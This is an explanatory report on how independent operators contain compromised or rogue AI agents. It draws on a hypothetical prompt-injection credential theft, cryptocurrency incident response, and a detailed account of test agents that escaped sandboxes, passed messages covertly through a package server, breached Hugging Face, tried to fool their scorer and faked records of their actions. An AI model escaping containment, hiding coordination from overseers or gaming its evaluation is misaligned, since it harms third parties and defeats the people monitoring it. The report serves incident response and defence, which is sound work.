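# Coordinated emergency response to a compromised agent across independent operators

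## Why no single operator can stop a compromised agent

In a coordinated emergency response, organisations with no authority over one another work together to stop one harmful actor that is active in all their systems at once. The actor may be a thief with stolen keys or an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in other companies' systems on someone's behalf. Each organisation can act only inside its own system, so the response depends heavily on how soon they find each other and what they agree to stop.

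In a hypothetical case, a furniture maker runs a purchasing agent that compares prices, orders timber and fittings, and pays invoices. The agent holds five sets of credentials, one each for its AI model provider, its cloud host, the furniture maker's bank, and two suppliers. One Friday evening, an outsider sends the agent a quotation with instructions hidden in the text. The agent follows them and sends the outsider copies of all five sets.

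The bank sees payments to an unfamiliar account and blocks the agent's access. The outsider then uses the furniture maker's credit with its two suppliers to order stock to a new address. One supplier finds the address odd and suspends the account. The other sees a large order from a good customer and ships it. The cloud host shuts down the machine on which the agent runs, but by then the outsider is using the copied credentials from a different machine. The model provider cancels the agent's key, but this doesn't affect the supplier logins. Four of the five companies have acted, and the theft continues through the second supplier.

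The furniture maker gave the agent its five credentials and is in the best position to have them all cancelled, provided that somebody there knows about the problem, has a current list of what the agent could reach, and can still get into the accounts that manage the credentials. Even then, it can only ask others to take some of the necessary steps, such as recalling a shipment from a supplier's warehouse or a payment from someone else's bank.

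The invented details are based on weaknesses that *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying an agent's login to a piece of hardware, identifies in five documented incidents. Credentials are stored where the agent and any code running beside it can read them, and they work from anywhere. They permit far more than the task requires and last far longer than it does. Services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it works for, which is why the second supplier saw nothing wrong. Safeguards often run inside the process they are supposed to constrain, so whatever subverts the agent can also subvert them. The five incidents were picked to illustrate different failures and cannot show how common those failures are, but *Agent Authenticator* also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source connectors between AI models and outside tools. Of these, 88% require credentials,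 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard way of granting access without handing over a password.

### Compromised agents and rogue agents

An agent is a program, usually one that runs on an AI model, that takes actions in other systems with authority someone has given it. Agents often act without continuous human intervention, a feature that six cyber-security agencies from five countries include in their joint definition, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. An operator is an organisation that runs a system the agent interacts with, and controls only that system. The bank, each supplier and the furniture maker are all operators.

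A compromised agent is one whose instructions, credentials or software an outsider has taken over. A rogue agent acts outside what its operator authorised, with no outsider directing it. Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), described a small case of a rogue agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

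Common usage doesn't distinguish rogue agents from compromised ones. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training page from a security company, uses the term for agents that are "malicious or compromised". OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, comes closer to the narrower sense, identifying rogue agents by their misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

Unlike a rogue agent, a compromised agent has an intruder to remove. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, responders to a suspected compromise usually revoke the agent's credentials, block its outgoing traffic, freeze its queued work, and preserve its logs and memory for investigators. They then look for the way the intruder got in, such as a document with planted instructions, and close it. The agent can go back to work once this is done and it has new credentials.

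Revoking a rogue agent's credentials helps, since a program without credentials can do little in other people's systems. But there is no entry point to close, and the agent would behave the same way if it were given new credentials. The repair has to change the model, its instructions or its permissions, which few parties can do, and a supplier or a bank is not among them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, divides incident work between organisations that deploy AI, which disable the affected applications and connections, and providers, which may have to retrain a model, roll back to an earlier version known to be safe, or restrict what agents can do.

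How far responders can trust what an agent's owner tells them depends on whether the agent is compromised or rogue. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) points out that security reporting assumes a malicious outsider and treats the system's operator as the injured party, whereas safety work protects other people from the system itself. The owner of a compromised agent is a victim and wants it stopped, but messages from the owner's accounts may come from the intruder. The owner of a rogue agent is best able to stop it, but may be slower to call because the owner is also likely to face questions about the damage.

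Responders often will not know at first which of the two they face. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attacker whose model was unknown. OpenAI (2026) then identified the source as its own models, which it was testing internally. Responders can revoke credentials before they know the answer, since doing so makes sense either way, but they have to know it before they switch anything back on.

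### How cryptocurrency moves, and who can stop it

Most of the experience with emergencies of this kind comes from cryptocurrency, and following it requires a few terms. A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what, copied across many computers that belong to different people. A transaction is an entry that changes the record, such as by moving ten coins from one account to another. Accounts appear as addresses, which are strings of characters with no name attached. To move coins out of an address, the holder signs the transaction with a private key, a secret number that only the holder should know. Anyone else who learns the number can also move the coins. Validators check the signatures, put the transactions in order and add them to the record in batches called blocks. A validator's influence is usually proportional to the coins it has staked, or locked up as a deposit.

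A validator's software treats a thief's transaction as valid if it has a valid signature, and no central authority can reverse it later. Reversing it requires a change to the software that the whole network runs. The Ethereum blockchain made such a change in 2016 to reverse a theft of over $60 million, and *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) cites the episode as a turning point for the field.

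Some token issuers and exchanges can also block transfers. A token is a digital asset on a blockchain, and some tokens have an issuer, a company that creates them and may keep the power to block addresses that hold them. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency, most often the dollar. The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026) explains that Tether and Circle, which issue two of the major stablecoins, can freeze them remotely, whereas bitcoin and ether have no issuer who could freeze them. An exchange is a company where customers buy and sell cryptocurrency. It commonly holds their keys, so it can refuse a withdrawal much as a bank can.

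A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold assets and move them according to fixed rules. A protocol is a group of these contracts that offers one service, such as lending. A bridge connects two blockchains, typically by locking tokens on one and creating matching tokens on the other. A multisig is an account that acts only when a set number of its keyholders sign, for example four out of six. Protocols often give control of their emergency functions to a multisig.

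Suppose a thief gets hold of an exchange's keys, sends out stablecoins, which their issuer could freeze, and trades them for ether through a protocol, which its multisig might be able to pause. The ether then crosses a bridge to another blockchain and heads for a second exchange. A different party could stop the theft at each step. The furniture maker was in the same position with its bank and its suppliers.

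### Five ways to stop something

Responders have five main interventions, and confusing them leads to bad decisions.

| Intervention | What it stops | What it leaves running | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Movement of particular accounts or assets | All other accounts, and the system itself | Yes; whoever imposed it can normally lift it |
| Pause | A service, a protocol or an agent, wholly or in part | Everything outside the paused part | Yes; resuming is the intention |
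| Halt | All transactions on one blockchain | Other blockchains, and companies' internal systems | Yes, once enough validators restart |
| Revocation | Use of one credential, wherever systems check that it is still valid | The agent itself and its other credentials | Rarely; the usual remedy is a new credential |
| Clawback | The holder's control over particular assets | Other holders' assets | Only through another transfer |

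Terminology varies across the field. For example, Liu and colleagues' "network freezer" is a halt because it suspends all activity on a blockchain.

A freeze applies only to the accounts it lists. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes how Sonic Labs, the company behind the Sonic blockchain, froze a suspected thief's addresses in November 2025, but 78.5% of the funds were still lost. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the thief signed approvals that let a different, unfrozen address move the money. The same problem arises when an agent has already passed some of its authority to another program.

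A pause can stop some operations and leave others running. A lending protocol can suspend forced sales of borrowers' collateral while still accepting deposits and repayments. The furniture maker's bank could likewise stop payments to new recipients and allow those to existing recipients.

Revocation works better for AI agents than for cryptocurrency because the bank or cloud host that issued an agent's credential can cancel it. A private key has no issuer to cancel it, so an owner who learns of a theft in time can only move the coins to a new address before the thief does. The nearest equivalent is to remove a stolen key from a multisig's list of signers. The protocol Radiant Capital did this in October 2024, a few hours after an attack that used its developers' wallets.

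Clawback is the only one of the five measures that returns what was taken. On a blockchain, it may mean destroying the tokens in a thief's wallet and creating the same number elsewhere. It takes property without the holder's consent, and if responders picked the wrong holder, correcting the mistake requires a second clawback.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists who study distributed systems distinguish safety from liveness, and Elem and Talmon apply this distinction to emergency powers. Safety means that bad things, such as theft or an invalid entry in the record, do not happen. Liveness means that good things, such as a legitimate payment going through, eventually do. Emergency measures generally sacrifice liveness for safety. In October 2022, the validators of BNB Chain stopped the whole blockchain during an attack on its bridge, which limited the theft but also held up people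 who had nothing to do with it.

Liveness requires only that legitimate activity eventually proceeds, so a three-hour halt does not strictly violate it. The delay can still harm anyone with a deadline. If the furniture maker's bank blocks all outgoing payments on a Friday evening, it stops the theft but may also hold up wages. If the alarm was false, the disruption has no benefit to offset it.

Stopping more of a system does not always make it safer. If a pause prevents a borrower from repaying while prices fall, the borrower may lose collateral. An attacker can also steal the power to stop the system or provoke its use, and Elem and Talmon count that power as an additional target.

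When several operators are involved, one that stops the agent disrupts its own customers, while much of the benefit goes to the others. The attacker can also move to the operators that haven't stopped it. An operator acting alone may reasonably conclude that stopping the agent isn't worthwhile, even when the operators as a group would be better off if they all did.

### What thefts by people can teach about AI agents

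The attackers in most of the cryptocurrency cases were human, so these cases are poor evidence about why an AI agent might misbehave or what it would try next. North Korean hacking teams took 76% of the value stolen in crypto hacks in 2026 up to April, in two attacks, according to the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs (*North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*, 2026).

These thefts are much better evidence about the responders. Independent companies, with no shared authority over them, had minutes or hours to stop a single actor moving between their systems. The Straits Times reports that the thieves who took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026 moved most of it in about 20 minutes. The furniture maker faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Anyone can check the outcome of these thefts, because the transfers and many of the interventions are timestamped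 on public ledgers. Little comparable evidence exists for AI agents, whose operators keep their logs private.

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. An emergency mechanism could in principle have helped in 601 of them, and somebody used one in 130. They could verify the timing of 52 interventions. Among those where a small group of keyholders had the power to act, the median time from the first credible alert to the freeze, pause or halt was about 30 minutes. Full containment time runs until the harmful activity can no longer continue, which can take longer. Sonic Labs had its freeze in place and most of the money still got away. Half an hour is fast for people who may be asleep when the alert comes, but the figure covers only well-documented cases in which somebody acted and leaves out the far larger number in which nobody did.

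Operators responding to a compromised agent lack the shared record that cryptocurrency responders have. An exchange in one country and an issuer in another can look up the same address and see the same transfer of stolen coins. In the furniture maker's case, the bank sees only a strange payment and the supplier sees only a strange delivery address. Neither can see the other's records, and neither can find a reason in its own records to ask.

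## Recognising that separate alarms are one incident

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each investigated an intrusion without knowing at first that it was the same one. They were in contact on July 17 but didn't make the connection until July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that two of them had already stopped working.

No outsider directed the agents that broke in, so they were rogue rather than compromised. In its technical report, OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking other systems without authorisation.

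### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing this kind of work, to see what the models could do. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release.

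Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these tended to look for ways to cheat. The sandboxes shared a server that supplied software packages. The agents found that they could leave messages for each other on this server and reach the internet through it. Once online, they collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own software to enter the production systems that serve its customers. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of those systems to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories.

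### Two investigations of one intrusion

| July 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Agents check that the exposed credentials work | An agent shares 14 of the credentials with other agents |
| 11–13 | Agents enter the production systems and spread | The tests continue |
| By 16 | Staff find the intrusion, contain it and report it to law enforcement | Agents turn to OpenAI's own research systems |
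| 16 | Discloses the intrusion, source unknown | – |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intruder reached its data |
| 19 | – | Receives an alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials in preserved files and makes contact |
| 21 | – | Discloses that its models were responsible |

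Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real security alerts from daily noise, and said it discovered the break-in by correlating several signals. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The public disclosure on July 16 described the attack in some detail but contained no hostnames, account names or other identifiers that another company could look for in its own logs.

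OpenAI learned of the incident and asked whether its own data was affected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this enquiry to July 16, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's later technical report gives the date as July 17.

The question was natural for a customer, but OpenAI was also running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test at the time. Hugging Face had described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, many thousands of automated actions, and software that looked like a security-research tool. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's own responders had found that somebody had taken over the package server its test agents used. These facts are easy to connect in hindsight, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have connected them on July 17.

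The July 19 alert concerned odd use of internal credentials linked to the package server. At that point, OpenAI had no sign of a link to Hugging Face. The alert came from an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI considers separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without that attack, there would have been no such alert, and the match would probably have had to start with Hugging Face.

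### How they made the match

OpenAI's investigators traced some of the agents' files to an account at another company, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents had used an already public credential to enter the account, where they stored tools and stolen data. OpenAI preserved the files and arranged to remove them from public view. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files.

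They contacted Hugging Face to get the credentials replaced. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It also said its investigation had turned up the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

These pieces of evidence vary in strength. Stolen credentials can circulate, so two intruders may hold the same ones, and OpenAI concluded only that a single incident was possible. The storage account is somewhat better evidence, though anybody who came across the public credential could have used it. The hostname belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research, and an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use it in an attack on Hugging Face. Someone could still have planted the hostname to mislead investigators, but OpenAI could check that against its own logs.

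The match depended on OpenAI keeping the files. If its responders had deleted them, they would have had no Hugging Face credentials to ask about. It also depended on a direct conversation, since Hugging Face had not published the hostname or the account name. OpenAI's report does not specify when Hugging Face first saw the hostname or whether anything in it pointed to OpenAI. If Hugging Face already had the hostname during the July 17 exchange, one more question then could have established the match three days earlier.

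### How long it took

According to a disclosure published on Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face contained the intrusion "earlier this week". The last agent activity OpenAI records there was on July 13, so containment fell between July 13 and July 16. OpenAI recognised its own part four to seven days later.

Hugging Face was rid of the agents during those days, but the tests were still running and agents continued to work their way into OpenAI's research network. Even on July 19, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. By comparison, the median in Elem and Talmon's cryptocurrency cases was about 30 minutes where a small group of keyholders could act, although a theft on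 a public ledger is easier to recognise than odd behaviour by an internal account.

OpenAI had also received alerts well before July 19. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package server to pass messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

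On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the server. The next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it, so they took the server offline, revoked credentials and set up a replacement. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight UTC that night.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The rebuild cleared the board as a side effect. One part of OpenAI had seen the board in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June, but the people who decided in July that the tests could resume did not have either group's information. Teams within one company can evidently fail to connect their alarms for much the same reasons that separate companies do.

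Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, considers this timeline the interesting part of OpenAI's report. OpenAI was more guarded, writing that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Its caution has some merit, because models often cheat on tests, usually in harmless ways, and a laboratory that stopped for every instance would get little done. But by June 27 the agents had crossed boundaries between sandboxes and were probing the network around them, which goes well beyond looking up an answer. Containment came more than three weeks after that day's alert.

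OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate knowing what to look for.

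### Stopping the source and warning others

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it had to do more than stop the tests. In the first hours of July 20, its responders ended six pods (small units of running software) and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. They then blocked ExploitGym from starting anywhere in the company and cut off the research sandboxes' outbound connections. They also started rebuilding the affected cluster.

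By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models, and had locked away their weights, the files that make up a trained model. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version, which had been in light use. A company can only stop the copies of an agent that it knows about, and OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt tests across the organisation.

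Other companies needed different warnings. JFrog, which makes the package-server software, needed to know about the flaws so it could fix them, and Hugging Face needed to know which credentials to cancel. On July 28, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in separate tests. The agents had used one of the four as a relay and another for storage, and had only read from the other two. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services directly. This was probably the only practical way to reach the account holders, who were customers of those services and had no relationship with OpenAI.

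### Tracing an attack to the company behind the agent

Before July 20, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but did not know whose they were. It could not tell whether they ran on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on a model that anyone could download.

The address an attack comes from may not help investigators link separate alarms. In this incident, the agents launched part of the attack from an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud host, had left open to the internet, and they sent other requests through public web services. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. An investigator who traced that part back to its source would have reached Modal's customer, who was another victim.

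The company that runs the agents has the best records. OpenAI brought in two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and 1.2 million entries on the message board. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, which no victim could have established from its own logs.

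Attribution therefore depends heavily on whether the company behind an agent investigates and then discloses what it finds. OpenAI published its involvement the day after the match. A company that preferred to stay quiet could have replaced nothing and told nobody, leaving Hugging Face with only a hostname and an unconfirmed suspicion.

Even good internal records need to be read carefully. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues reconstructed them approximately, and most transcripts were missing small pieces. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of some of their own actions. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material, and reported that it made errors they did not catch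 for some time.

The investigation was independent but narrow. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment. OpenAI set the period they could cover, which ended on July 13, and agreed on seven questions with them. The company's own detection and response were out of scope. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the account of what happened between July 17 and July 20 still relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

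### When a responder's AI models refuse to help

Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions had failed, but the investigators still had to separate them from those that had done damage. They used AI agents, which did in hours what would usually have taken days.

Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models from providers it did not name. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

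Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Filters would offer little protection if they let through anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack. A provider can instead check who the responders are and give them fuller access, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face through its trusted access programme. But OpenAI announced this access on July 21, after the log analysis that Hugging Face had described on July 16. An organisation that may need such access would benefit from applying before an incident. Hugging Face advises having a capable model tested and ready to run in-house, which also works if the provider turns out to be the source of the attack.

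### How the public account changed

Many of the first public details were incomplete or wrong, as often happens while an incident is under investigation. On July 21, OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release" model. A week later it said the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. On July 27, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a technical timeline of the attack itself, but two days later Fortune noted that key dates were still missing from the public account.

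The estimated number of agents changed most. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that early accounts suggested one or two. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Stopping one agent out of 700 achieves very little, and the rest could read what it had posted.

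The agents' purpose is still somewhat in dispute. OpenAI first described them as looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that many of the agents had already obtained the hidden text by a shortcut, and that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. A responder anticipating the agents' next target would protect the stored solutions if OpenAI's explanation were right, or the scoring system and its logs if Wijk and colleagues were right.

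According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company also first understood the whole incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as one of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. On the day OpenAI's technical report came out, Forlini's news article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) still listed things the company had not disclosed.

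Anthropic and Meta later made similar disclosures. Anthropic's disclosure concerned agents that escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters article. The article covered a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to investigate both Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, *Agentic containment escapes* (Kennedy, 2026) already treated the Hugging Face intrusion as one of a group of related incidents. As such incidents become more common, a company with an unexplained break-in will have more possible sources to consider and will be more likely to settle on the wrong one.

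### Testing whether two incidents are one

The July case suggests several checks for a responder who suspects that another organisation is dealing with the same agent.

1. Ask whether the activity could have come from inside. A company that runs agents should search their logs, and its own recently closed incidents, for the period in which the other organisation was under attack. OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached its data, and could have asked itself what its agents had been doing that weekend.

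2. Compare exact identifiers, and consider how many unrelated people could have had each one. Two intruders may easily use the same public screenshot service. They are less likely to share a credential that existed only inside the victim's production systems. The two organisations can compare credentials without revealing them by exchanging hashes, which are short codes computed from them.

3. Ask whoever issued a stolen credential whether it still works and, if not, when and why they cancelled it. In the furniture maker's case, its bank could learn from one call to the cloud host that the agent's machine had been shut down an hour earlier.

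4. Put both timelines into the same time zone and check the order of events. OpenAI's timeline has a Hugging Face server first giving up confidential data at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and credentials from Hugging Face appearing on the agents' message board at 05:04. If Hugging Face's logs show the same leak at 04:38, coincidence is a poor explanation. If the credentials had appeared on the board before the leak, they must have come from somewhere else.

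5. Try to explain the evidence as two incidents. In May, OpenAI's agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials, during unrelated research work, and OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July break-in. The source and the target were the same, but the work was different. The opposite mistake is also possible. On July 19, agents running on a different model used key material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. A responder who dismissed them as unrelated because the model was different could have left that material in place.

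6. Stop the suspected agents and see whether the activity ends at the other organisation, but don't rely on this alone. Activity at Hugging Face fell sharply on July 12, partly because many of the agents had simply reached the end of their runs.

A responder can act before finishing these checks. Replacing a credential that may be stolen does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so OpenAI was right to contact Hugging Face before it knew the incidents were connected. But responders should wait to publicly name another company as the source until that company has had a chance to check its own logs, because a false match can do lasting damage.

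## Reaching the other operators and sharing evidence

All of these checks require a contact at another operator. The furniture maker's bank doesn't know which cloud host the agent runs on. Even if it did, a call on a Friday evening might well reach a sales line that is closed until Monday.

People who find flaws in AI models already have this trouble. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* reports that even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a flaw, that organisations collect different information under different rules, and that reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't speed up reporting it to the next. Operators trying to stop a theft in progress can't wait to find the right contact, as people reporting a flaw often can.

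### What to arrange in advance

The most basic requirement is a contact who answers at any hour. *Critical Contacts*, a template from the Security Alliance (SEAL), a non-profit that responds to cryptocurrency thefts, lists whom to call at each partner and when. In the most severe incidents, the list's owner calls an emergency hotline first, then the company's own decision makers, outside security partners, and finally lawyers if money is gone or regulators may take an interest. A company that calls its lawyers first may lose the half hour in which a pause would help most. The template also calls for quarterly reviews and occasional tests.

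For an AI agent, the contact list should record each credential the agent holds, who issued it, and who at the issuer can cancel it at night. Both the list and the responders' conversation should be kept where the agent can't reach them. *SFC Incident Response*, a SEAL certification checklist, requires a primary and a backup channel on different platforms, with a record of who has access. If responders use company email and the agent has access to it, an intruder who has taken over the agent can read their messages during the response.

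The person who answers also needs a way to verify the caller. A stranger who phones a bank and asks it to block a customer may be a responder or a fraudster. Security Alliance's *Radar* warns of attackers who pose as white hats, researchers who look for security flaws in order to protect systems. They send cryptocurrency teams what looks like a demonstration of a flaw, but running it lets the attackers run commands on the team's machine. The usual defence is to hang up and call back on a number the two organisations exchanged earlier. It also helps if the recipient acts only on what it can check. A bank needs to trust a caller much less to look at one payment in its own records than to open a file.

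Operators can share evidence only if they have kept the right records. In *When the Playbook Breaks* (2026), Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues recommend recording the prompts an AI system receives, its outputs, its tool calls, its document searches, and the identity of the user behind each interaction. Shared identifiers should link these records, since one attack may run through several agents and look harmless in each log. Because prompts routinely contain personal data, the paper also recommends restricting access to the logs, masking data where possible, and deleting records after a set time.

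These records are mainly for investigators. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that voluntary incident databases usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, which would help explain its actions. Garris, in *ISO/IEC 25870*, presents a draft international standard for the data in AI incident reports, which covers only incidents that cause harm. A supplier deciding whether to ship an order needs an account name, a delivery address, the time of the theft and a number to call back, but not the agent's reasoning. Two companies could agree on the format of such a short message in an afternoon.

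Finally, operators need legal protection, because a supplier that suspends a good customer on a competitor's warning may breach its contract if the alarm is false. The furniture maker can largely solve this itself by adding a term to its contracts that lets a supplier suspend the agent's account in good faith for, say, 24 hours.

### From a message to a war room

SEAL has put most of this into practice with SEAL 911, a free hotline that volunteers run around the clock. It grew out of the improvised group calls that cryptocurrency developers used to hold during thefts.

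The team behind a protocol under attack first messages the hotline's automated account on Telegram. Security Alliance's *SEAL 911* provides a template for this message, with the protocol's name, the attacker's transactions, the amount at risk and a short description. The team also opens a war room, a voice channel to which it invites people it trusts, and assigns roles. One person runs the room and gathers the multisig's keyholders. A scribe keeps the shared record, and others set priorities, operate the smart contracts, look after the website and talk to the public.

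The work then runs in parallel. Analysts trace the stolen funds and list the affected addresses. The person in charge of the contracts pauses them if possible and runs defensive scripts the team wrote beforehand. The web lead can switch off deposits and build a page where users cancel permissions they gave to a vulnerable contract. The communications staff bring other organizations into the response by looking for security contacts at the bridges and lending protocols that the attack may affect next, and by asking block explorers, the websites where people look up transactions, to label the attacker's addresses.

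For each movement of stolen funds, the scribe records the original address, the transaction, the amount, the destination and whether anyone has recovered the money, with all times in UTC. An exchange can act on a single entry without understanding how the attack worked. The guidelines call for a small war room at first and forbid members from speaking to the press. They also warn about a note-sharing tool that publishes private notes after about 48 hours.

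According to the Security Alliance, the hotline has handled more than 3,300 emergencies and protected over $180 million, with an average response time of under 30 minutes. That is roughly $55,000 per emergency, so many of the cases are probably small. The response time is impressive for volunteers, but a theft as fast as the one at Binance could be largely over by then. A team that can pause its own contracts should therefore do so while it waits for an answer. It should not copy the sequence in the alliance's guidelines, whose invented sample timeline puts the pause 35 minutes after the first alert and 15 minutes after the message to the hotline.

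In May 2025, an attacker took about $12 million in staked ether from one of the markets on Cork Protocol, which lets people insure against a token losing its intended value. Cork's team paused the other markets, and the theft did not spread to them. The pause could not recover the stolen funds, which the attacker had exchanged for ordinary ether. Ordinary ether has no issuer that can freeze it, so responders could only trace the funds and warn the exchanges and bridges where they might turn up.

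### Permission to rescue funds

A white hat can sometimes use the same flaw as the attacker to take the remaining money before the attacker does, then give it back. Without permission, this looks much like theft. The Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement, which SEAL maintains, lets a protocol grant permission in advance by adopting the agreement publicly on a blockchain.

The permission covers only active exploits, so a researcher who finds a flaw that nobody is attacking has to report it in the ordinary way. The rescuer must send the money to a recovery address that the protocol chose when it adopted the agreement, so nobody has to work out during an attack which address is genuine. According to Security Alliance's *Our Initiatives*, the rescuer has 72 hours to return the funds, and the reward is 10% of what they recover, up to $1 million.

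Under these terms, somebody who had rescued all $12 million from Cork could have earned $1 million, or about 8%. The cap limits the reward on rescues above $10 million, so a $100 million rescue would earn only 1%. The reward is unlikely to persuade many thieves to return the money, since they could keep all of it. It compensates people who were already inclined to help for the legal and technical risks they take.

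Much of the legal risk remains. The protocol can promise not to sue, but its promise doesn't bind a prosecutor, a foreign court or a company outside the agreement whose assets were in the same smart contract. A rescuer who makes a mistake may also fall outside the terms. SEAL points eligible researchers to a legal defence fund that pays their lawyers, which suggests the agreement doesn't fully protect them. The agreement also doesn't help a protocol that nobody reaches in time.

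An equivalent for AI agents would have to be narrower because a rescuer's actions would be harder to verify. Anyone can see on a public ledger whether a rescuer returned the money, but nobody can easily check that a rescuer who entered a company's servers to remove an agent didn't also copy the customer database. It is much safer to let operators suspend accounts in their own systems than to let them enter someone else's.

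### Who pays for the hotline

SEAL's weekly reports for November 2026, listed in Security Alliance's *Intel*, show between 60 and 99 incidents a week. SEAL was struggling to raise money that month. *Security Alliance's latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026) reported that three SEAL projects had asked for $370,000 in a fundraising round that opened in mid-September and had received $206. After a SEAL contributor complained publicly, donations rose to about $47,000, which was still too little for any of the three to qualify for a share of a larger pool.

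The three projects were threat intelligence, a record of security audits, and the published guidelines. The shortfall suggests that companies are reluctant to pay for preparation that also benefits everyone else, so an emergency service for AI agents would probably need compulsory fees or a few large sponsors. It doesn't mean that SEAL 911 is about to close, because the hotline was not one of the three projects and SEAL has regular donors, including the Ethereum Foundation.

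### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

AI companies have no equivalent of SEAL 911. However, on August 4, 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would share what they learn from incidents. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters.

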